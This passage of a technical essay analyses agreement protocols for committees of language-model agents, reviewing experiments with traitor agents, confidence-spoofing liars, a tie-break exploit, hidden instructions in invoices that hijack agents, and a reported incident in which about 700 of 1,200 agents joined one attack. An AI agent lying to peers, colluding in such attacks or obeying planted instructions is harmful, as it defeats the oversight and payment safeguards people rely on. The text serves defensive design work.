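Limiting the answers to "approve" and "refuse" removes differences in wording, but nodes can still disagree. Suppose nodes 0 and 1 refuse, node 2 approves, and node 3 sends "approve" to the bank and "refuse" to the accounts system. The bank may receive the two approvals first and pay, while the accounts system receives two refusals and books the invoice as unpaid. Two matching replies are enough in PBFT only because correct nodes always return the same result.

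### Three ways to keep models out of the replicated program

All the remedies make the model's output an input to the process instead of its result. The nodes agree on what the models wrote, treat it as part of the command, and run the remaining steps in ordinary code.

Nodes can agree on the inputs and then run ordinary code on them. For example, the leader's model reads an invoice and fills in a form with the supplier, the amount and the account number. The nodes agree on this exact form, and each runs the same program to check it against the supplier list and the spending limit. Castro and Liskov allow a leader to choose a value this way if the other nodes can check it with a deterministic rule. A program can check that an account number belongs to a supplier, but not that the supplier did the work. A faulty leader could also send everyone the same wrong amount. The protocol can guard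 against this by requiring the leader to include signed amounts from 2f + 1 nodes and having every node use the median. When f = 1, at most one of the three amounts comes from a faulty node, so the median must fall within the range of the amounts from correct nodes.

Agents can vote on a fixed set of options, such as whether to approve a payment. Each agent runs its model once, and its code signs "approve" or "refuse". The leader puts the signed votes of seven of the ten agents into one command, and once the nodes agree on that command, they all count the same seven votes. Because the leader picks the seven, a faulty leader can swing a simple majority. Suppose six of the seven correct agents refuse and one approves. The leader can combine that approval with three from faulty agents and include only three of the refusals, so the payment is approved by four votes to three. Requiring seven approvals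 ensures that at least four correct agents approved, but it also lets three faulty agents and one overcautious one block any payment.

**A deterministic rule can map answers to classes.** In *BASE*, Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov use abstraction to let replicas run existing off-the-shelf software. In one service built this way, each replica ran a different file system, and a layer of code around it translated its behaviour into a common form. Code can likewise turn "€1,200", "1200 EUR" and "EUR 1.200,00" into 120,000 cents. This works when answers differ only in form.

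Normalizing answers before comparing them works less well when their content differs slightly. If the rule rounds to the nearest hundred, 1,049 becomes 1,000 and 1,051 becomes 1,100. Any rule with boundaries can separate close values in this way. Grouping texts by similarity has a different problem, because answer A may be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are too far apart to count as the same. The groups then depend on which pair the program compares first. Asking another language model whether two answers mean the same thing brings back the original difficulty, since four copies of that model may disagree.

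| Remedy | What the nodes agree on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and ordinary code | One completed form | The form is wrong in a way that no program can check |
| Fixed options | A list of signed votes | The leader picks favourable votes, or too few agents agree |
| Deterministic classes | Each answer's class | Similar answers fall on different sides of a boundary |

Voting on fixed options suits the payments committee best, because its question has only two answers and the company wants several judgements on each invoice. The other remedies can support the vote, with code converting the amount into cents beforehand and carrying out the payment afterwards. The agents can still explain their votes. If each explanation is sent as exact text with the signed vote, every node stores the same words, and the counting program ignores them.

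## Whether language-model agents carry out an agreement protocol

In the theorems, a correct node executes its algorithm exactly. Ordinary programs do this unless they have a bug or the hardware fails, but a language model that reads the rules in a prompt may not follow them. An agent that departs from the protocol counts as faulty even if nobody has tampered with it. A committee of ten agents could therefore exceed its limit of three faults even if none of them is malicious.

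Researchers have mostly tested whether language-model agents can carry out an agreement protocol by asking groups of them to settle on a number. In an early test, *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), agents started at different points on a line and had to meet at the same point. Some prompts described an agent as extremely stubborn or extremely suggestible. Experiments from 2026 also include traitors among the agents.

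### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues gave each honest agent a random number from 0 to 50. The agents exchanged proposals in rounds until two thirds of them voted to stop or 50 rounds had passed. A run counted as valid consensus only if all honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another.

Without traitors, a short program solves this in one round. Each node sends its number to everyone, and they all take the smallest. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, and reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, a loss of liveness, and these were far more common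 than agreement on a bad result.

Agents reached valid consensus less often when their prompts included a warning that Byzantine agents might be present, even though none were. The larger model reached it in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long with the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real traitors to eight honest agents on the larger model, with 25 runs for each number of traitors. A single traitor made the success rate collapse, again mostly because runs timed out. The stopping rule and the prompts may have caused some of these failures. The traitors' instructions recommended voting to continue, so with four traitors among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents also had conflicting instructions, with one line requiring all agents to propose the same number to win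 and another requiring only the honest agents to agree.

No algorithm could have scored 100% in the runs with traitors, because the validity test is strict: the chosen number must come from an honest agent. Suppose nine agents announce nine different numbers, and one agent is a traitor that otherwise behaves like the rest. Any number a rule selects could be the traitor's. The one-third theorem doesn't guarantee validity in this strict sense. Still, this limit explains few of the failures, since most runs ended without a decision.

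### A filter written in code

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* describes a similar game with fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and a growing number of traitors. Each agent saw only the numbers from the previous round. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds, with no vote on stopping, and succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end, regardless of who had first proposed it.

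Under the one-third bound, fifteen honest agents can tolerate up to seven traitors, since the total of 22 agents is 3 × 7 + 1, but the agents failed with fewer. With six traitors, none of 30 runs succeeded, including ten that lasted 30 rounds. With two traitors, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% across batches of ten runs that differed in length and temperature (a setting for how much a model's answers vary). Batches this small can't show much about the effect of length or temperature.

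The experiment then added a filter between the agents. Before a model receives the numbers, ordinary code sorts them and removes the f smallest and the f largest. If f is 2 and the numbers are 3, 5, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 48 and 49, the model receives only 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24. With this filter, the agents agreed in nearly all runs.

The designer doesn't need to know the exact number of traitors. When the filter removed six numbers from each end even though there were no traitors, the agents agreed in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten without the filter. But removing twelve numbers from a group of fifteen leaves at most three, so the code largely determined the result. If the code had gone further and taken the median of the full list, all honest agents would have agreed at once without any decision by the model.

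The filter also kept working when there were more traitors than the theorem allows, but the attack was weak, so this doesn't refute the theorem. The traitors didn't know about the filter, and they had instructions to push towards 0 or 50, the numbers it removes. According to the paper, a cleverer traitor could propose numbers inside the honest range.

### What these experiments test

Both experiments used small models. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested larger ones on an easier problem, in which agents had to agree on 0 or 1 and could talk only to their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both among the stronger models of mid-2025, succeeded every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99% of cases, and Llama 4 Scout in 67%. The Claude and Gemini agents could also usually elect a leader, which requires exactly one agent to claim the role. Gemini 2.5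 Flash succeeded every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89%. Across the whole benchmark, performance fell as the networks grew.

| | Berdoz and colleagues | *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* | Grötschla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Honest agents | 4 to 16 | 15 in the main test | 4 to 16 in the main test |
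| Traitors | None to 4 | None to more than the bound allows | None |
| Success | Same number, and an honest agent started with it | Same number | Same answer, 0 or 1 |
| Sample | 25 runs per setting with traitors | 10 or 30 runs per setting | 27 networks |

The small models' failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the larger models' success is little evidence of how they would perform with traitors present, and agents that all answered 0 regardless of their inputs would also have passed.

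Neither experiment with traitors really tests the one-third bound, because the agents failed at an easier problem than the one in the theorem. Berdoz and colleagues didn't let a traitor send different numbers to different agents, and in the other experiment each agent broadcast a single proposal per round. Without such equivocation, every agent has the same list after one round, and agents that apply the same fixed rule to that list get the same result, however many traitors there are.

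The agents also had a goal and some advice, but no algorithm. In one experiment they were told to propose a number that would help to reach consensus, and in another to move towards the bulk of the proposals. Two agents can both follow that advice and end up with 20 and 21. The results therefore show that small models given the goal of agreeing don't reliably do so. None of the three experiments tests whether a strong model could execute OM(1) step by step from a written description.

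No published experiment appears to have tested the frontier models of 2026 in such a game with traitors. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest with a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it measures whether agents answer a mathematics problem correctly, not whether they all give the same answer.

### Weighting agents by confidence

Several research groups have designed agreement procedures for language models. Most of these procedures use the models' capacity to judge the quality of another node's answer, an ability that processors in flight computers lacked.

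Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weight each agent's answer by its confidence. An agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The confidence can be a number the agent states or the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

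Zheng and colleagues report that this works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, far beyond the one-third bound. With the probe and a direct link between every pair of agents, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100%. With stated confidence, the share rose only from 26% to 30% on questions about safety.

However, the six "Byzantine" agents ran on a slightly weaker model, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, and reported their confidence honestly, whereas a true Byzantine node can claim any confidence. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per subject, picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The result shows that confidence can help a group find its most competent member, but it is an average over those questions and does not prove a threshold.

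Suppose nine agents on the payments committee refuse an invoice with a confidence of 0.9, and a hijacked one approves it with a confidence of 1.0. All nine adopt its answer in the first step, and the payment goes through. Lee and colleagues tried this kind of attack on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With one liar among seven agents and a direct link between every pair, the majority answered none of the problems correctly. Before any messages were exchanged, the four strongest agents had been right 78% of the time. A probe that reads the model's activations would be harder to fool than a stated confidence, but only if somebody trustworthy runs the model and the probe, since an outside company that supplies a dishonest agent could also supply false readings.

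### Judging the neighbours

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers with its own model and ignores what they say about themselves. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then rewrites its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for several rounds.

Here F is the maximum number of bad agents allowed among any one agent's neighbours, not across the whole group. Lee and colleagues count both liars and honestly mistaken agents as bad. They also require the network to be connected well enough that, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

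Lee and colleagues derive two properties from this. First, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Second, the network stays connected when each agent ignores F neighbours. Neither property proves that the agents will agree or be right. The first compares only scores, so if an agent's model wrongly gives a correct answer 0.2, a lie that scores 0.3 can pass. They acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and stay wrong.

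In their tests, the method did much better than confidence weighting. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer in 73% to 75% of cases, compared with 47% to 50% for confidence weighting. Each group in that test had only seven agents, including one liar and two running on a weak model.

Discussion lowered the honest agents' accuracy in the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, although that test's results look the most impressive. Four honest agents faced three liars on HMMT-25, another mathematics competition. Each honest agent had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by at least four to three. After the discussion, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under confidence weighting.

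The attack was also a weak test. The lying agents repeated poor answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1.0, but Self-Anchored Consensus does not use claimed confidence. A better test would use lying agents that write their answers to get high scores from the model that evaluates them.

### Separate judges and team structure

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) split the group into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score them on five criteria. The system has no leader that could be faulty. It combines the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. As with an ordinary median, a minority of extreme scores can move it only a limited distance.

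This design comes closest to a classical fault model. Jo and Park assume a synchronous network, signed messages, and a broadcast protocol that gives all evaluators the same answers and scores, and they require honest majorities among both workers and evaluators. But the threshold comes from the geometric median and limits only how far liars can distort a score. Whether the best answer wins depends on how well the honest evaluators judge. In one worked example, the honest evaluators gave a wrong answer 83.0 points and a correct one 55.6.

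Jo and Park extended that example by adding liars to eight honest evaluators. The system picked a correct answer with up to six liars. With seven, it picked the traitor's answer, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered the liars eight to seven. This is a single question, so it only illustrates the limit.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the system was right 71 times, against 64 and 50 for two rules in which agents vote on a leader's answer. Jo and Park estimated the two lower scores without running complete leader-based systems. They assumed that the leader's answer ranks about a third or half of the way down the list of answers, where an unremarkable leader could get just enough votes. The system took about 221 seconds to reach agreement however many agents were faulty, while the simulated leader-based systems slowed down with each faulty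 leader.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested how one faulty agent affects teams organised in different ways. They rewrote the agent's instructions or inserted errors into its messages, in teams that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in teams that pass work from one agent to the next, 10.5% in teams of equals, and 5.5% in hierarchies, where a senior agent compares several versions of the work.

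These averages cover four kinds of task and don't show how many faults a team can survive. In the hierarchies, the faulty agent was always a subordinate. In two of the other teams, Huang and colleagues found that corrupting the agents that hand out work led to worse results than corrupting the agents that carry it out. A hierarchy may therefore do well when a subordinate is faulty but badly when the agent judging the work is faulty.

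Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct their messages recovered most of the accuracy lost to faulty agents. In one programming team, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3% with a faulty agent and rose to 75.0% with both measures. But the models relied more on comments than on code. When a faulty agent left a bug in place and added a comment that the bug was fixed, agents in all six systems accepted the program.

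### Code around the agent

The evidence favours running the agreement protocol in ordinary code around the agent and letting the model decide how to vote. The filter experiment is the most direct support, but it shows only that a little code helped a weak model against a crude attack. The stronger reason is that the theorems apply to nodes that follow the protocol, and code follows it far more reliably than a prompted model does.

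Even rare mistakes reduce the number of hijacked agents a committee can tolerate. Suppose three of the ten agents are hijacked, which is the most the committee can tolerate, and each of the other seven breaks the protocol by accident in 5% of runs, a made-up figure. If these accidents are independent, at least one of the seven breaks the protocol in about 30% of runs, which puts the committee over its limit. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but counting votes and checking signatures requires no judgement, so there is nothing to gain from having a model do it. Instructions hidden in an invoice also can't change how a separate program counts votes, unless the agent has permission to edit that program.

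Using models for more than the votes also takes more model calls. Self-Anchored Consensus needs 91 for seven agents and six rounds, while the payments committee needs ten, one for each vote.

A protocol enforced by code can still contain a bad rule. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a coded protocol that certifies agents' verdicts on a claim, then found a flaw in it. Suppose five honest agents say the evidence is insufficient and three say it supports the claim. Two traitors join the three, making the vote five to five. The published tie-break rule then picks "support", and five similar opinions are enough for a valid certificate. Traitors could plan this attack just by reading the specification. A four-line change requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the flaw. The payments committee's rule of seven votes out of ten would also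 have stopped the attack, because neither side had more than five.

Xu and colleagues proved that certifying the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts can't settle any more cases than certifying the verdicts alone, if both methods have to give the same guarantees. In their tests, the two methods settled exactly the same cases.

Filtering out bad reasons was also difficult, because honest agents' free-text explanations differed from one another more than the traitors' explanations differed from honest ones. A filter that measured similarity of meaning therefore couldn't separate them. A stricter output format cut the variation among honest agents to about a twentieth and left the traitors' deviation unchanged. A payments committee that wants its code to compare reasons should have its agents fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the order number and the delivery date, although seven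 agents can still make the same mistake on the form.

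## Agreement on a wrong decision

A company that lets a committee of agents spend its money wants three separate things. All the agents should record the same decision. The decision should be right, meaning they approve an invoice only if the supplier did the work and the amount is correct. Acting on the decision should also be safe, because paying a genuine invoice can still do damage if it empties the account the day before salaries are due.

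An agreement protocol provides only the first property. He and Yu call the second semantic validity and the third execution safety. Semantic validity implies execution safety only if the definition of a valid decision covers everything that must stay intact, in this case the account balance.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a database and needs to free disk space. It finds a backup directory named "active", which holds the database's only active restore points. The agent takes the name to mean that a backup is in progress and proposes to delete the contents. The command has correct syntax and the agent has permission to run it, so a consensus protocol would carry out the deletion on every node.

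### What validity conditions cover

Protocols differ in which validity condition they impose. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) lists the main conditions in the literature. The table states them for a committee that has to agree on an amount.

| Condition | What it requires of the decided amount |
|---|---|
| Weak validity | If all nodes are correct and have the same input, it is that input |
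| Strong validity | If all correct nodes have the same input, it is that input |
| Correct-proposal validity | Some correct node had it as input |
| Median validity | It is close to the median of the correct nodes' inputs |
| Interval validity | It is close to the k-th smallest of the correct nodes' inputs, for a chosen k |
| Convex-hull validity | It lies between the smallest and largest inputs of correct nodes |
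| External validity | It passes a fixed test |

This committee has so far used strong validity, which *Make Every Word Count* (2022) and some other papers call strong unanimity. Weak validity requires much less, because it allows any decision if even one of the ten agents is faulty.

All the conditions except the last compare the decision only with the nodes' inputs. If every correct agent misreads an invoice for €1,200 as €12,000, strong validity requires the committee to decide on €12,000.

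Civit and colleagues treat a validity condition as a rule that lists the allowed decisions for each possible set of correct nodes and their inputs. They prove that, under partial synchrony, a group with n ≤ 3f can satisfy such a rule only if some fixed value is always allowed. Nine agents, of which up to three may be faulty, could satisfy a rule that always allows "refuse" by always refusing, but they could not satisfy strong validity.

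Part of the proof relies on a node being unable to tell a faulty, silent node from a correct, slow one. The node must decide the same way in both cases, so the rule has to allow at least one decision that is valid in both. For n > 3f, Civit and colleagues give a general algorithm in which the nodes first agree on a list of n − f inputs, then decide a value that the rule allows in every situation consistent with that list. If no such value exists for some list, no algorithm can satisfy the rule.

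External validity falls outside this scheme because it tests the value itself. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines the test as one that all nodes know and can compute efficiently. A proposal may come from a faulty node, and may include a proof that helps nodes check it. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) credits the idea to Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup, and notes that any valid value is acceptable. A faulty agent could therefore get an associate's genuine invoice paid before all the others every week. Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman later added a limit on how likely the group is to decide on a faulty node's proposal.

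### When the test is a judgement

"The payee is on the supplier list" works well as an external test because ordinary code gives the same answer on every node that has the same list. "The supplier did the work" is a less reliable test if each agent has to ask its own language model, because the models may give different answers.

Suppose agents 1 to 7 accept an invoice and sign a certificate for paying it, but agent 8, which is also correct, runs a model that rejects the invoice. If the others decide "pay", agent 8 can't satisfy both agreement, which requires it to decide "pay" too, and external validity, which forbids it to decide a value that fails its own test.

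A designer can remove this conflict by changing the test to "the payment order carries seven valid signatures from different agents", which every node can check with the same result. He and Yu call this conventional external validity and point out that it concerns only the form of the certificate. The test no longer checks the invoice. If seven correct agents all believe a forged delivery note, the certificate passes, even with no Byzantine agent on the committee.

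### Separate allowances for lies and mistakes

He and Yu's model, a July 2026 preprint from OpenKedge.io, keeps the usual limit on Byzantine nodes and adds two more. They apply to *compliant* nodes, which follow the protocol but may judge badly:

- *f* is the largest number of Byzantine nodes.
- *e* is the largest number of compliant nodes that endorse the same wrong proposal.
- *u* is the largest number of compliant nodes whose support is unusable when a proposal is right. They may refuse it, abstain, answer too late, or answer in a form that the others can't match.

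The limits e and u are statistical. The designer chooses a small probability for each and accepts that the true number will exceed the limit that often. A certificate needs q approvals, and q has to meet three conditions:

- *Correctness: q > f + e.* A bad invoice can collect at most f approvals from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken ones. If a certificate needs more than that, the bad invoice can't get one.
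- *Agreement: 2q − n > f.* Two certificates share at least 2q − n signers, and, as in PBFT, at least one of these must be compliant. Mistaken agents don't count against this condition, because each still signs only one vote per request.
- *Progress: q ≤ n − f − u.* The Byzantine agents may withhold their votes and another u agents are of no use, so a good invoice can rely on only n − f − u approvals.

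If e and u are zero and n = 3f + 1, then q must be 2f + 1, which is the quorum size in PBFT.

Take a committee of thirteen agents with f = 2 and u = 2. Agreement requires 2q − 13 > 2, so q must be at least 8. Progress requires q ≤ 13 − 2 − 2, so q can be at most 9. The number of agents that may share a mistake then settles whether any threshold works:

| e | Lowest q for correctness | Lowest q for agreement | Highest q for progress | Possible q |
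|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 11 | 8 | 9 | none |

When e = 3, the designer can choose the threshold. A threshold of 9 would stop bad invoices even if six agents shared a mistake, while a threshold of 8 would stop them only if no more than five did. But a threshold of 8 lets good invoices through even if three compliant agents are unusable.

When e = 8, adding two agents could solve the problem, since fifteen agents can use q = 11. This works only if the new agents don't make the same mistake as the other eight. If they do, e rises to 10 and the committee again has no workable threshold. He and Yu prove that if copies of one model can form a certificate by themselves, the chance of a wrong certificate is at least the chance of an error that all the copies share, no matter how many more copies are added.

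For the original ten agents with f = 3, agreement and progress together require q = 7 and u = 0. Tolerating one compliant agent that wrongly refuses (u = 1) requires twelve agents and q = 8.

### Why votes alone can't establish correctness

He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on who voted and how can guarantee a right decision. For example, the same seven agents might sign approvals of invoice 4471 after seeing the same documents in two different situations. In one, the supplier delivered the goods. In the other, nothing arrived and the delivery note is a good forgery. The messages are identical, so any such rule that accepts the invoice in the first case also accepts it in the second. A rule that avoided this error by rejecting both would never approve a payment.

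The designer needs information from outside the vote to avoid this. He and Yu list an exact test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a justified limit on how many compliant nodes will endorse a wrong proposal. Their own model's correctness guarantee depends entirely on the last of these, the limit e.

The proof permits any pattern of errors, including one in which all agents are always wrong together. Votes can still be good evidence if the errors are known to be less correlated than that. Suppose each of ten agents approves 10% of bad invoices. If their errors are independent, seven or more will approve the same bad invoice about nine times in a million. If they always make the same mistakes, this will happen one time in ten, and the certificate will look the same as it would with independent errors.

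Experiments suggest that designers can't assume the favourable case. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied polling where no convenient check for truth exists. Across five benchmarks and models, it brought no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some models reach confident agreement on false claims when they talk to one another. The models tested had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

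He and Yu report that a panel of agents using their system, Semantic Quorum Assurance, approved 0.3% of unsafe changes to computer infrastructure, compared with 18.5% for a single agent. They tested the system themselves on 500 scenarios and left the ambiguous ones out of the safety figures. The system also required the panel to include different model families and roles, weighted votes by past reliability, and gave some members a veto, so counting votes may explain only part of the improvement.

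Requiring a wide voting margin protects against traitors but not against shared mistakes. Xu and Ounis distinguish four guarantees for a certified verdict: all honest nodes derive the same record, the record has enough valid signatures, the recorded reasoning is close to that of the honest agents behind it, and the verdict is right. In the tie-break attack on their protocol, the first three held and the fourth failed. They prove that requiring a lead of more than f votes would have prevented this, because f traitors can't create such a lead alone. But "right" in this proof means the verdict that more honest agents favour than any other, so if all the honest agents share an error, the wrong verdict gets the widest possible lead.

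### Estimating e and u

The designer has to measure e and u on tasks with known answers. For this, He and Yu propose running the committee on valid and invalid proposals, then counting the false approvals of each invalid one and the unusable votes on each valid one. The designer takes a high value from each set of counts, adds a margin for sampling error, and checks whether any q fits.

The preprint illustrates this with seven agents, f = 1 and made-up figures. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so correctness requires all seven votes, but progress requires a threshold of at most four. A mix of three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and q = 5 works. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it provides no evidence that mixing models would lower e that much. The preprint reports no measurements of e or u.

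Ruling out rare failures takes very large samples. If the company tests its committee on 500 forged invoices and e is never exceeded, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that e would be exceeded on fewer than about 0.6% of such invoices. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need the same result on about three million forgeries. He and Yu likewise warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim that strong.

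A deeper problem is that an attacker can choose the task. The proposed measurements only describe how often more than e agents err on a task drawn from the test set's distribution. Suppose that, of a thousand equally common kinds of forged invoice, 999 fool at most three of the thirteen agents and one fools nine. A threshold based on e = 3 looks safe 99.9% of the time, but a forger who discovers the remaining kind can use it every day and get nine approvals each time without help from a Byzantine agent.

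He and Yu acknowledge this, and say that either the limit must then hold for every task the attacker could choose, or the designer must count agents the attacker can influence as part of f. A sample of past invoices can't show that the limit holds for every task, because the attacker can write something new. Counting the influenced agents in f is realistic only if there are few of them. That is doubtful here, because the protocol gives every agent the same package of evidence so that they all vote on the same case, and one poisoned document in it reaches the whole committee.

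The estimates also go out of date. He and Yu suggest that estimates should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, its tools or its sources change, but a company that rents its models may not learn of every change. Stricter prompts can lower e but raise u, because agents that approve fewer bad invoices may also refuse more good ones.

### Counting mistaken agents as Byzantine

A simpler approach is to treat every mistaken agent as Byzantine and use an existing protocol unchanged, which requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. The table compares this requirement with the smallest committee that satisfies all three of He and Yu's conditions.

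| f | e | u | Agents needed with separate limits | Agents needed if mistaken agents count as Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 31 |

The simpler method needs more agents because it allows for mistaken agents signing contradictory votes, which compliant agents never do. It is therefore safer when mistaken agents might not be compliant. The separate limits depend on each agent signing only one vote per request, even when its model makes errors. Ordinary code that holds the agent's signing key can enforce this.

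For the committee of ten with a threshold of seven, the simpler method tolerates three bad agents of any kind. With separate limits, the same committee could tolerate one Byzantine agent and five others that approve the same bad invoice. It could still pay a good invoice if the Byzantine agent stayed silent and two others wrongly refused.

The simpler method doesn't include u, so the designer has to check separately that enough agents will support a good invoice. The designer also still has to estimate e. If all the agents may make the same mistake, neither method works, however many agents there are.

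### Checks outside the vote

Agents do not need to vote on whether an answer is correct if a program can check it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that mathematics and code often have external verifiers that reliably filter out wrong answers. If one of 25 attempts at a program passes a complete set of tests, the group can use it, whereas a majority vote might discard it. Similarly, if a proposal comes with a formal proof, one agent has to find the proof and the others only have to run a proof checker.

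The payments committee can check many things in code:

- the account number matches the supplier's entry in the register;
- the invoice matches an order and a delivery record;
- nobody has already paid it;
- the payment leaves enough money in the account.

If every node runs these checks on the same data, external validity works as intended. Seven approvals from language models can't override a failed check, because the correct nodes will not sign. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such rules in its model of agents that use blockchains. A permission rule can depend on the current state, for example to enforce a spending limit, whatever the agent's model recommends.

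The nodes still need an agreement protocol to decide the order of payments. Without one, two invoices could each pass the balance check on different nodes when the account can cover only one.

Code can check only what someone has specified and recorded. The deletion command in He and Yu's example had valid syntax and the right permissions, so it would have passed a check of only those two things. A delivery record helps catch a forged invoice, but the company then relies on whoever entered the delivery. If nobody can reduce a question to a test, such as whether a consultant's advice was worth its price, a person with the authority to decide has to answer it.

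People can't review everything, though. He and Yu warn that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. The company could reserve human review for large payments, new suppliers and invoices that don't get enough votes. A failed vote doesn't prove an invoice is bad, and He and Yu's design lets the system pass such cases on. The reviewer needs the original documents and a way to contact the supplier, because someone who reads only the agents' summaries can easily repeat their mistake.

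## Independent faults and shared models

Ten agents that run on the same model are likely to fall for the same forged invoice, and a hidden instruction that hijacks one may well hijack the rest. The proof that ten nodes can tolerate three faulty ones still holds, but the designer may have no reason to believe that at most three will be faulty.

### Where independence matters

The theorems require only that no more than f nodes are faulty, and they hold even if one attacker controls all f. Papers on AI agents sometimes treat independent failures as a further condition. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, for example, He and Yu write that classical Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". The mistake is understandable, because Castro and Liskov list independent failures among PBFT's assumptions. But their safety argument depends on how many nodes two quorums share, which is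 the same whatever caused the faults.

Designers may know roughly how often one agent fails, but to choose f they have to estimate how often more than f fail at once. He and Yu are right that it is unsafe to assume independence when making this estimate for language models. Without stronger evidence, their system assumes that failures within a model family are highly correlated, up to the point where the agents always fail together.

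Suppose each of the ten agents is faulty in 5% of runs. If the faults are independent, the chance of exactly k faulty agents is C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of ten. Adding this up for k from four to ten gives about a 0.1% chance that at least four agents are faulty. Now suppose that a single cause, such as a bad model update, also makes every agent faulty in 1% of runs.

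| Agents | Faults tolerated | Chance of more faults, if independent | Chance with the common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.00002% | 1.00% |

Going from ten agents to 31 makes the committee thousands of times safer if faults are independent, but it hardly makes a difference with the common cause. In that case, no number of extra copies can bring the risk below 1%.

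METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one attack in July. A protocol without signatures can tolerate at most 399 faulty nodes in a group of 1,200. The count alone doesn't show how many of the 700 acted from a common cause and how many were drawn in by other agents.

### When some cases are hard for everyone

A shared weakness can do a lot of damage without affecting every agent every time. Eckhardt and Lee worked out why for separately written programs, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that check each other's work. If two agents err independently on any given case, the chance that both are wrong is:

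(average error rate of the first) × (average error rate of the second) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two agents' error rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 95% of forged invoices are crude, and each agent accepts 1% of those. The other 5% are skilful, and each agent accepts 81% of those. Each agent then accepts 5% of all forgeries, as before. But any given pair of agents both accept 3.3% of forgeries, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. About 5% of forgeries are accepted by at least four of the ten agents, compared with 0.1% if errors were independent. This happens even though no agent influences another.

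These mistakes would count towards e, He and Yu's limit on shared wrong endorsements, because the agents still follow the protocol. The same calculation applies to f if some hidden instructions hijack most models and others hijack hardly any.

### Separately written programs

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them are wrong falls exponentially with the number of versions.

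Knight and Leveson tested that condition in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programmers worked without communicating, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and found that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of error, many of them in geometric calculations.

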